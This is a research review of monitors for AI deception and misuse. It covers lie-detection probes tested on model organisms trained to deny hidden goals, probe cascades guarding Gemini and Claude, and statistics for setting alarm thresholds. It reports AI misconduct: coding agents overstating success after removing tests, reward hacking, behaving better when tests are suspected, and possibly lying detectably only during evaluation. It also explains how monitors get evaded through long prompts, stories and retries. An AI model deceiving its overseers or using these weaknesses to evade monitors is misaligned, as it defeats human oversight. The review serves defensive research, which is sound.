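Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues report is a balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance, while the 0.908 from FAR.AI is an AUROC. Cooney and colleagues' AUROC is 0.75, which is still much lower. Selection may explain some of the remaining gap, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and the honest denials that it did not, which removed doubtful cases from both groups.

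The headline results also concern different kinds of deception. In the agent tasks, the agent's prompt includes the instruction to pursue a side task, as in the prompted lies on which the older detectors also did well. The monitors saw neither that prompt nor the agent's reasoning, while the probes read activations that reflect the prompt. A probe could not succeed by detecting the instruction alone, because the steps before the side task began counted as harmless, but it could combine the instruction with the agent's latest action. A monitor without the prompt cannot do this. If an agent's hidden goal came from training, a probe would have no such instruction to detect.

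Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because they expect future models to reveal less in it. That choice is reasonable, but it means they did not compare their probes on the agent tasks with the kind of monitor that came first in the other study. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open models because their providers blocked many requests, so their results are weak evidence of how well those models can judge a transcript. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI reports that monitors without access to activations did much better than expected. A small trusted model could judge much larger suspects, partly by using its own knowledge as a guide to what the suspect knew. This approach helps little when the suspect has a secret goal, because the judge knows nothing about that goal.

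Training data probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. The Did-You-Lie probe learned from questions about which country a city is in, whereas the FAR.AI probes learned from 28 sources. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) had already found that a probe's success depends heavily on the pair of instructions used to produce its honest and deceptive examples. Yet when Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on that group's more varied data, its median on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one of the Qwen models used for the organisms and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the other. Training on more realistic lies may not be enough either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had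 produced themselves. On new kinds of case, the detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted to spot lies.

Nobody has separated these explanations on the trained organisms. FAR.AI measured the benefit of more data on SHADE-Arena, where the deception is prompted, and changed the probe design, the data and the scoring method at the same time. The agreement about scale does not cover the trained organisms either. All those with trained secrets had 27 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether such secrets become easier to detect as models grow. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also from FAR.AI, suggests a reason for the agreement, finding that the internal representations of larger models separate honest from deceptive responses more cleanly. It adds that more capable models may also be better at exploiting a detector's errors when training rewards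 them for it.

### Artificial liars and real ones

Every organism in these tests was trained to imitate a model that had been prompted to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues point out that the organisms' internal states may therefore resemble those of a prompted model, while a deployed model might learn to lie at any stage of its training and represent the lie differently. Their organisms also come from two closely related models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. Real cases could be harder, so a detector's success on these organisms is weaker evidence than its failure.

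FAR.AI describes its training data as largely artificial. In November it released *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of more realistic but still fully synthetic agent scenarios from several domains, to train new probes and to test the existing ones on models of different sizes.

The false answers that models developed in China give to some politically sensitive questions are closer to a natural case, because no experimenter planted them. On all but the smallest model, the FAR.AI probes separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, though the researchers had discarded every answer that their judge did not find clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Belief is also harder to establish here. A model that sometimes gives the truthful answer has the information, but it may still believe the official version on some of the occasions when it repeats it.

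Other cases come from ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overstatement of success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170. In one, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a test, then listed the tests as converted in its summary to the user. A developer could use such sessions to test a monitor because the transcript shows both what the agent did and what it claimed, but the hidden goals that worry auditors most leave no such record.

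An organism can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. FAR.AI built one that promotes a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and behaves normally with free users. When it denied having this goal to an enterprise customer, the axial probe caught 94% of the lies with 2% false alarms. When it gave the same denial to a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may believe it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag them. Even so, an auditor who asked only as a free user would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

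These results are harder to interpret if a model knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, on a task where Anthropic's models tend to cheat. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when tested, researchers have fewer real lies on which to try a detector. Models may also suspect a test without saying so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6, so researchers can't solve the problem just by discarding the transcripts that mention a test.

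A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also distort a detector's score. If prompts that induce lying look more like a test than prompts that encourage honesty, a probe that appears to detect lies might instead be detecting the model's recognition of a test. Researchers could check for this by giving honest and lying cases equally test-like wording.

Cooney and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and save subtler ones for deployment. They know of no direct study of this in lie detection. They think it may be easier to investigate than other kinds of strategic underperformance, because researchers can automatically check whether a lie escaped the detector. One team could therefore train model organisms to evade a detector as well as possible while another team tries to catch them, although such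 teams are unlikely to have the computing power used to train a frontier model.

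## Performance in deployment conditions

A monitor in a live product has to handle whatever users send. Some prompts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, some legitimate work looks like an attack, and some users keep rewording a request until it gets through. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary traffic, though they make up half of many test sets. Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a monitor built for these conditions. Their probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to identify because they resemble defensive security work, which is common and valuable.

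### Short training prompts and long real ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so they also built long test prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The basic linear probe missed 99% of these long harmful prompts.

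Averaging causes the failure. Suppose each token of a 100-token request scores 10, and each of 900,000 tokens of harmless code scores −1. The whole prompt then averages −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the code would average without the request.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$. With trained vectors $q_h$ and $v_h$ for each of several heads $h$, it then computes

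$$f = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h^\top y_j)\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_h^\top y_j)}$$

The monitor's attention probe uses the same softmax average as the 2019 classifiers. It still missed 88% of the long attacks, because a softmax gives every token some weight and a long prompt has many tokens. If $q_h^\top y_j$ is 5 higher for a token of the request than for a token of code, the request's token gets 148 times the weight, but 100 such tokens among 900,000 receive only 1.6% of the total weight. Kramár and colleagues describe the softmax as overtriggering on long prompts, but their attention probe missed long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts.

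Their first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

$$f = \sum_h \max_j \; v_h^\top y_j$$

Harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum, but they can raise it. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a prompt of 900,000 such tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. One MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Other probes using the same maximum flagged between 2% and 82% of those prompts, depending on their training and number of heads.

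The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the maximum over short windows. At each position $t$, a head averages the values $v_j = v^\top y_j$ of the last $w = 10$ tokens, using attention weights $\alpha_j$, and the probe keeps the highest average:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

The probe uses ten-token windows, so a stray token shares its window with nine others, while a request of ten or more tokens can fill one. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because their activations do not fit in the processors' memory.

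The table gives the percentage of cases each detector got wrong. The MultiMax column is for the probe that missed none of the long attacks.

| Test set | Linear | Attention | MultiMax | Windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
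| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 43.4 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

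Every test set differs from the training data. The ordinary prompts came from one Google product in training and another in testing, and the training data contained no jailbreaks or rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on separate validation data, using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. In testing, the weighted error was 2.6% for the window probe, 6.2% for the linear probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because false alarms count for so much more, a probe can have a low weighted error and still miss a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns.

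The paper states in one place that a probe outperformed all the language models, but in its main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower error than every probe. Some of the rates are also imprecise. For example, the percentages for harmless security conversations imply a set of only 61 conversations, so each false alarm adds 1.6 percentage points.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* includes heatmaps for an attention probe that show each token's attention score and the value that the attention multiplies. In one prompt, the value was high at the word "jammer", but the attention fell mostly on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. Showing both numbers avoids one fault of the 2019 heatmaps, which showed only the attention weights. Together, the numbers show how much each position contributes to the probe's score,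 but each position's activation also contains information from earlier words. They also don't show how the language model itself will respond.

### Cascades and their costs

To avoid running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt, Kramár and colleagues consult it only about prompts with middling probe scores. Their cascade has two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

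With about 8% of prompts going to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix), the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. Since the probe costs almost nothing, deferring 8% costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade beat Flash alone at a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring only about 2%. Most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking is tentative. Unlike a second stage that receives only flagged prompts, Flash can catch an attack with a middling probe score, but not one that scores below $\tau_1$.

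*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* instead treats the cases whose scores lie nearest the median as doubtful and sends them to the second stage. This suits its test sets, where half the cases are high-stakes, so the median falls between the two groups. In traffic where high-stakes cases are rare, the median would fall among ordinary harmless messages, and the method would send those to the second stage.

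Anthropic's researchers met the same problem with long prompts. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. A probe that averaged over tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. They improved it with an exponential moving average, which updates a running score at each token,

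$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2} s_t + \tfrac{1}{2} m_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the token's own score, and then takes the highest $m_t$ in the prompt. This probe performed between two separate classifiers that would cost about 2% and 9% as much as the main model. As the first stage of a cascade, it cut the cost of classification more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Those costs are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential. The design did less well on the Gemini tests, where it flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations.

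The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that reads every layer of the model and follows the reply as well as the prompt. It has to give a score at each token while the reply is still appearing, but each exchange in the training data has only one label. Ordinary training would therefore push up its scores on the harmless opening of an exchange that turns harmful later. To prevent this, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens into $\bar{z}_t$ and weight the training error at each position by

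$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'})}$$

Positions with low scores then carry almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalized, which suits a monitor that can stop a reply after a single alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system acts on a weighted sum of the two:

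$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Adding the probe's score to the classifier's works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, and combining them helped less.

In December 2025 Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first version of these classifiers. False alarms could make up at most 0.05% of the traffic, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful requests that month's traffic contained.

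A single monitor can also work as a cascade. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds terms that depend on products of two or more entries of the activation. The monitor stops after the linear term if the estimated probability of harm is already close to 0 or 1, and otherwise computes the next term. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, this matched the full calculation while using only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. But every term uses the same average over tokens, so the later terms cannot recover a short request that the averaging has diluted.

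### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". In one test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each harmful request in a story. To rule out stories that had become harmless, they checked that Gemini's reply was at least as harmful as that of a version without safety training. The window probe missed 42% of these attacks.

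An attacking model that was given ten turns, and told after each one whether it had got past the monitor, did no better than if it had repeated its first attempt ten times. An automated search for better attacker instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure is lower to the extent that some requests fail however they are worded, but a user who can keep trying has a large advantage.

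Anthropic tested its production system in a paid programme whose participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The participants found one such vulnerability, and no attack got all eight answers. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 in 695,000 attempts.

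This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few for a firm comparison. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. An intermediate system, a cascade without probes, gives another reason for caution. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got it to answer all the programme's questions, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

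A first stage that uses little compute also gives attackers an easier target. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that an attacker who can get a low score from the weak first stage never has to evade the strong second one. They had not tested their probes against people attacking them directly, so good results on recorded jailbreaks did not show whether the probes would withstand such attacks.

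### Other monitors in use

By late 2026 several developers were using activation probes as the first stage of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, then investigating agents and human responders. According to SC Media, the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, first screen the model's activations, then use a classifier to make the final decision on flagged traffic.

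Probes now have an alternative that does not read activations directly. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed and stored the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false alarms. Those percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so harm that both miss does not lower them. Anthropic has used the method since June and reports that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

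Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes to detect reward hacking by agents. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. The rates are probably high in part because the paper defines reward hacking broadly, with examples that include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

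The researchers looked for an internal signal by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The web texts that scored highly along the resulting direction included passages about gaming speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information. This is good evidence that the direction responds to the subject of cheating, but weaker evidence that models "know" they are cheating, since a model can represent a subject without applying it to its own conduct. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. A case that only the probe flags may instead be a false alarm, so the comparison depends on labels from a source other than the two monitors. Goodfire's commercial interest is another reason to want outsiders to provide those labels.

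In December, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warned that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. The published figures for the monitors above mostly describe performance on test sets or how often a system flags real traffic. The share of real harmful requests that a monitor catches is much harder to measure.

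### Why a good ranking can make a bad alarm

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, usually where false alarms are rare. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* ranked cases well, with a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The paper concludes that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

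Single words caused some of the errors. The probe flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people also scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probes noticeably, so a developer can correct some of these errors after seeing real traffic.

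The gap is similar in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. On the same benchmark, its monitor combining text and activations had an AUROC of 0.957. With a budget of 5% false alarms, however, that monitor caught only 64% of high-stakes cases, and the probe alone caught 50%. The thresholds were stricter than the budget required. The combined monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless cases, and a looser threshold would have caught more high-stakes ones.

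The result on AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the study's planted instructions, is more extreme. A probe that averaged activations over the agent's whole input had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold allowing 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This can happen if, for example, 8 of every 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below every harmful case. A random harmful case then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that only 5 of the 100 harmless cases exceed is above every harmful case, so the monitor catches none of them. It would catch them all if the operator could accept 8 false alarms per 100 harmless cases.

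The AgentDojo figures also use different units, since the AUROC is calculated from single attempts by the agent, while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts at the same task. The study had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance, so it treats the test as too small. Catching 0 of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still be poor.

The monitor with the highest AUROC may therefore not be the best one to deploy. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, training a probe for the low end of the false-alarm range lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. Yet with a 10% false-alarm budget, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. With a 5% budget, the same approach reduced detection from 72% to 57%. These results support measuring performance at the intended threshold, but the training method is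 not yet reliable.

### Repeated checks

An agent may pass through a monitor many times during one task, and a single false alarm can be enough to interrupt it. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-alarm rate $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has an independent false-alarm rate of $p = 0.05$, the chance of no false alarm in ten checks is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so 40% of harmless tasks would set off an alarm. With 20 checks, 64% would. To keep the rate for the whole task at 5%, each of the ten checks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

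Checks on the same task are seldom independent, because they read overlapping text. If a task has ten checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if their false alarms never coincide. The rate for one check doesn't determine where a system falls in that range, so the developer has to measure false alarms per task.

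The same study regrouped its AgentDojo results by number of attempts and set a new threshold for each grouping, with a 5% budget. The text-based classifier caught 5 of 14 harmful cases with one attempt per case, and 2 of 38 with ten. More attempts give a harmless case more chances to produce a high score, so the threshold has to be higher to stay within the budget. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few cases, but a result for one attempt clearly cannot be applied to a system that retries.

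### Harmless cases needed to set a threshold

A developer usually sets the threshold by running the monitor on harmless cases and choosing a score that few of them exceed. With a small sample, even the highest harmless score may be too low. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases would in fact exceed that score, then every case in the sample came from the remaining 95% or less, which has a probability of at most $0.95^m$. To keep this risk of error to 5%, the developer needs

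$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

Certifying a 5% threshold with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. A 1% threshold requires 299, and a 0.1% threshold requires 2,995. Counting ten attempts at one task as ten independent cases would invalidate the certificate.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting thresholds on its web-agent task, too few to certify a threshold even at a 10% false-alarm rate. Its rule in that situation was to raise no alarms, so the absence of false alarms is not evidence that the monitor worked well. On the high-stakes benchmark it had 69 harmless cases, just enough to certify the highest harmless score as a threshold but nothing lower. The monitor therefore used little of its 5% false-alarm budget. More harmless cases would allow a lower threshold, and probably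 more detections, with the same confidence.

The certificate also assumes that future cases resemble the sample. The study used 100 harmless AgentDojo cases to certify a probe's threshold at just under 9% false alarms. On the test tasks, the probe fired on 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 19%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would occur about once in 600 times, so the tasks must have differed in a way that raised the rate. A monitor can also meet its false-alarm budget on average while one group of users gets most of the false alarms. At the 5% budget, the text-based classifier's two false alarms both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where its false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 3% overall.

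### When harm is rare

Even a monitor that keeps to its false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $p$ of cases is harmful, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{D\,p}{D\,p + F\,(1-p)}$$

If one in 10,000 requests is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that detects 80% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones would catch 80 of those 100 and also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of its 10,079 alarms, 80 would be real, or about 0.8%.

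For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Certifying a threshold at that rate with the rule above would take more than 37,000 independent harmless cases, which is a large part of the reason for adding a second stage. If a slower check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, 76 of the remaining 176 alarms would be real, or 43%.

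The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's refusal rate. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 refusals per million could be correct, and at least four in five would fall on harmless requests. That may be acceptable, since only about one harmless exchange in 2,000 would be refused. The target behavior is far more common in Goodfire's benchmarks. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, about 99% of the alarms from a monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms are correct. On traffic where hacking is rare, most of the same monitor's alarms would be false.

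The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss could do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

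## What to require before a monitor is relied on

How much evidence a monitor needs depends on how its output is used. If a person reads every flagged case, a false alarm takes a few minutes to review. If an alarm automatically halts an agent, a false alarm stops legitimate work. If a developer cites the absence of alarms as evidence that a model is honest, the errors that matter most are misses, because nobody sees them.

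### Three levels of claim and eight details

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao separates three claims a developer might make about a monitor, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

1. *The information is accessible.* A probe fixed in advance ranks new cases better than chance.
2. *The probe adds predictive value.* Adding it to a capable text classifier that makes its prediction at the same moment improves the results by more than sampling error would explain.
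3. *The alarm policy is valid.* With a threshold set on independent cases, the monitor keeps to its false-alarm budget and catches enough harmful cases.

Gao treats the benefit of acting on alarms as a separate matter, because a correct alarm can still lead to a harmful interruption.

A claim at any level also needs eight details, which Gao calls an Operational Validity Contract. The table gives them for Gao's test of whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output.

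| Detail | What the developer states | In the planted-instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a rival without activations may read | Everything visible to the agent up to and including the planted text |
| Identity | What may not occur in both training and testing | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the model | Before the agent's first step after the planted text |
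| Unit | What counts as one case | One task with up to ten attempts |
| Comparator | Which rival, with what data and computing power | Word statistics, tool names and forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | Which cases set the threshold | 100 harmless cases from separate tasks |
| Cost | Delay, review time and needless interruptions | Partly measured; review and interruption costs unknown |

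If a developer changes any of these details, the result supports a different claim, and Gao requires an argument that the old evidence still applies.

Gao wrote a program that assigns each monitor the highest level its evidence supports and withholds a level when evidence is missing. No monitor reached the top level in any of the four test settings. The monitors for high-stakes conversations and for refusals reached only the predictive value level. The two agent monitors reached only the accessibility level, because reading activations was not reliably better than reading text.

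For the top level, Gao required a detection rate of 80% at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. The refusal monitor came closest, with 72% and 78%. Gao does not present 80% as a general standard, and a lower figure would not have changed the verdict. The program also required a minimum number of harmful test cases, set in advance, but the high-stakes and refusal tests had no such minimum. The study therefore shows that a monitor can fail these requirements, but it includes no monitor that passes. It also doesn't estimate how often monitors fail, since the four settings are not a random sample.

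### Tests for three uses

A developer can use a monitor to sort cases for further review, to block or halt something without review, or to support a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the argument would include the claim that the model is not deceptive.

The table lists proposed tests for each use. In its last column, "published" means researchers have stated the rule, and "inferred" means the rule is a proposal based on their results.

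| Test | Needed for | What counts as passing | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | All three | The probe improves detection at the chosen threshold, and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero. For review, equal detection at lower cost is enough | A word list might do as well | Published by Gao; exception for review inferred |
| Seed variation | All three | Twenty retrained probes give the same verdicts on the other tests | One training run can be lucky | Inferred |
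| Shifted data | All three | Detection and false alarms stay within stated limits in every domain of use | Training examples can share a style that real cases lack | Inferred |
| Counterfactual pairs | Blocking, safety case | The harmful member scores higher in at least 90% of pairs | The probe may detect the topic or the wording | Inferred |
| Independent adversarial testing | Blocking, safety case | Outsiders who know how the monitor works rarely evade it in as many attempts as a real attacker would have | People adapt to a monitor | Practice published, pass mark inferred |
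| Certified threshold | Blocking | Enough independent harmless cases to certify the false-alarm budget with 95% confidence | A small sample can put the threshold too low | Published by Gao |
| Intervention | Safety case | The probe's direction has at least half the effect of the best direction found | The claim concerns what the model is doing | Inferred |
| Verified-belief models | Safety case | The probe misses few enough independently built models to support the stated risk | The right answer is known | Inferred |

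The numbers 20, 90% and one half are starting points. A developer should set them before seeing any results, as Gao did with the 80%. Retraining a logistic probe with a new seed hardly changes it, so the developer should vary the training examples instead. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, for instance, Duan trained each probe five times, each time on a different 85% of the data.

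Only the safety case needs an intervention, because only it makes a claim about the model's internal state.

### Pairs that differ only in the target

A counterfactual pair is two cases that differ only in the property the monitor should detect. Suppose a coding agent ends two runs of the same task with the words "All tests pass". In one run the test output shows that they passed, and in the other it shows a failure. The topic, the length and the agent's closing words are the same, so a probe that reads only those features cannot tell which report is false.

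As a simple model, let $t$ be 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one, and let $c$ stand for everything else about the case. If the probe's score is $f = a\,t + b\,c$ plus some noise, then within a pair

$$f_{\text{false}} - f_{\text{true}} = a + \text{noise}$$

because $c$ is the same in both members and cancels. A probe with $a = 0$ ranks the members correctly half the time. The same probe could have an AUROC near 1 on an ordinary test set if $c$ happens to differ between the false and true reports there.

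Hollinsworth and colleagues built something close to this for hints that lead a model to change its answer. They sampled up to 16 answers to each hinted question to get both an honest and a deceptive one, which left 197 to 601 questions per model. They also compared two models that deny the same hidden goal when only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe readings still separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that the readings contain more than the wording, but weaker evidence that they track belief, because the two models were also fine-tuned differently.

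Good pairs are hard to write. Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts, for example, included some odd sentences. A person should check a sample of the pairs to confirm that the prompts in each pair differ only in the intended way.

### An invented probe

In this invented example, a developer trains a probe on software tasks to detect when a coding agent's final report contains a false statement that the agent had evidence against. The agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, and 2% end in such a report. The developer sets the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% per task.

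| Test | Invented result | Review | Blocking | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Catches 62% of 500 false reports; a text classifier catches 45%; interval for the gain, 12 to 22 points | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Seed variation | Twenty retrained probes catch 59% to 64%, with the same verdicts on the other tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shifted data: customer service | Catches 41%, with 2.4% false alarms | Pass | Fail | Fail |
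| Counterfactual pairs | The false report scores higher in 276 of 300 pairs (92%) | Not needed | Pass | Pass |
| Independent adversarial testing | Outsiders get a false report past it on 33 of 60 tasks, with ten tries each | Not needed | Fail | Fail |
| Certified threshold | 640 independent honest software tasks; 299 needed | Not needed | Pass for software | Not needed |
| Intervention | Swaps along the probe's direction change 3% of reports; random directions, 2%; the best direction found, 40% | Not needed | Not needed | Fail |
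| Verified-belief models | Misses the lies of 4 out of 10 models with hidden goals | Not needed | Not needed | Fail |

These results support using the probe to select reports for review. On software tasks, it flags 124 of the day's 200 false reports and 98 honest ones, so 56% of the flagged reports are false. On the same volume of customer-service tasks, it flags 82 false reports and 235 honest ones. A team that can read 400 reports a day can review all the flagged reports in either setting, and the probe's pass on shifted data assumes a team of that size. The probe still misses 76 false reports a day on software tasks and 118 on customer-service tasks, so the team should also read a random sample of the reports it does not flag.

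The results do not support blocking. In customer service, the monitor would stop 235 honest tasks a day. On software tasks, the probe failed only the adversarial test, but that failure is serious because outsiders evaded the probe on more than half of the tasks. The developer could instead pause the agent and let the user resume it. A false alarm would then do much less harm, but the probe would be just as easy to evade.

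For the safety case, the result on models with hidden goals matters most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal and lies about it, and that the probe never fires on an honest model. If the probe also stays silent on this one, the chance of a hidden goal becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.4}{0.10 \times 0.4 + 0.90} \approx 4.3\%$$

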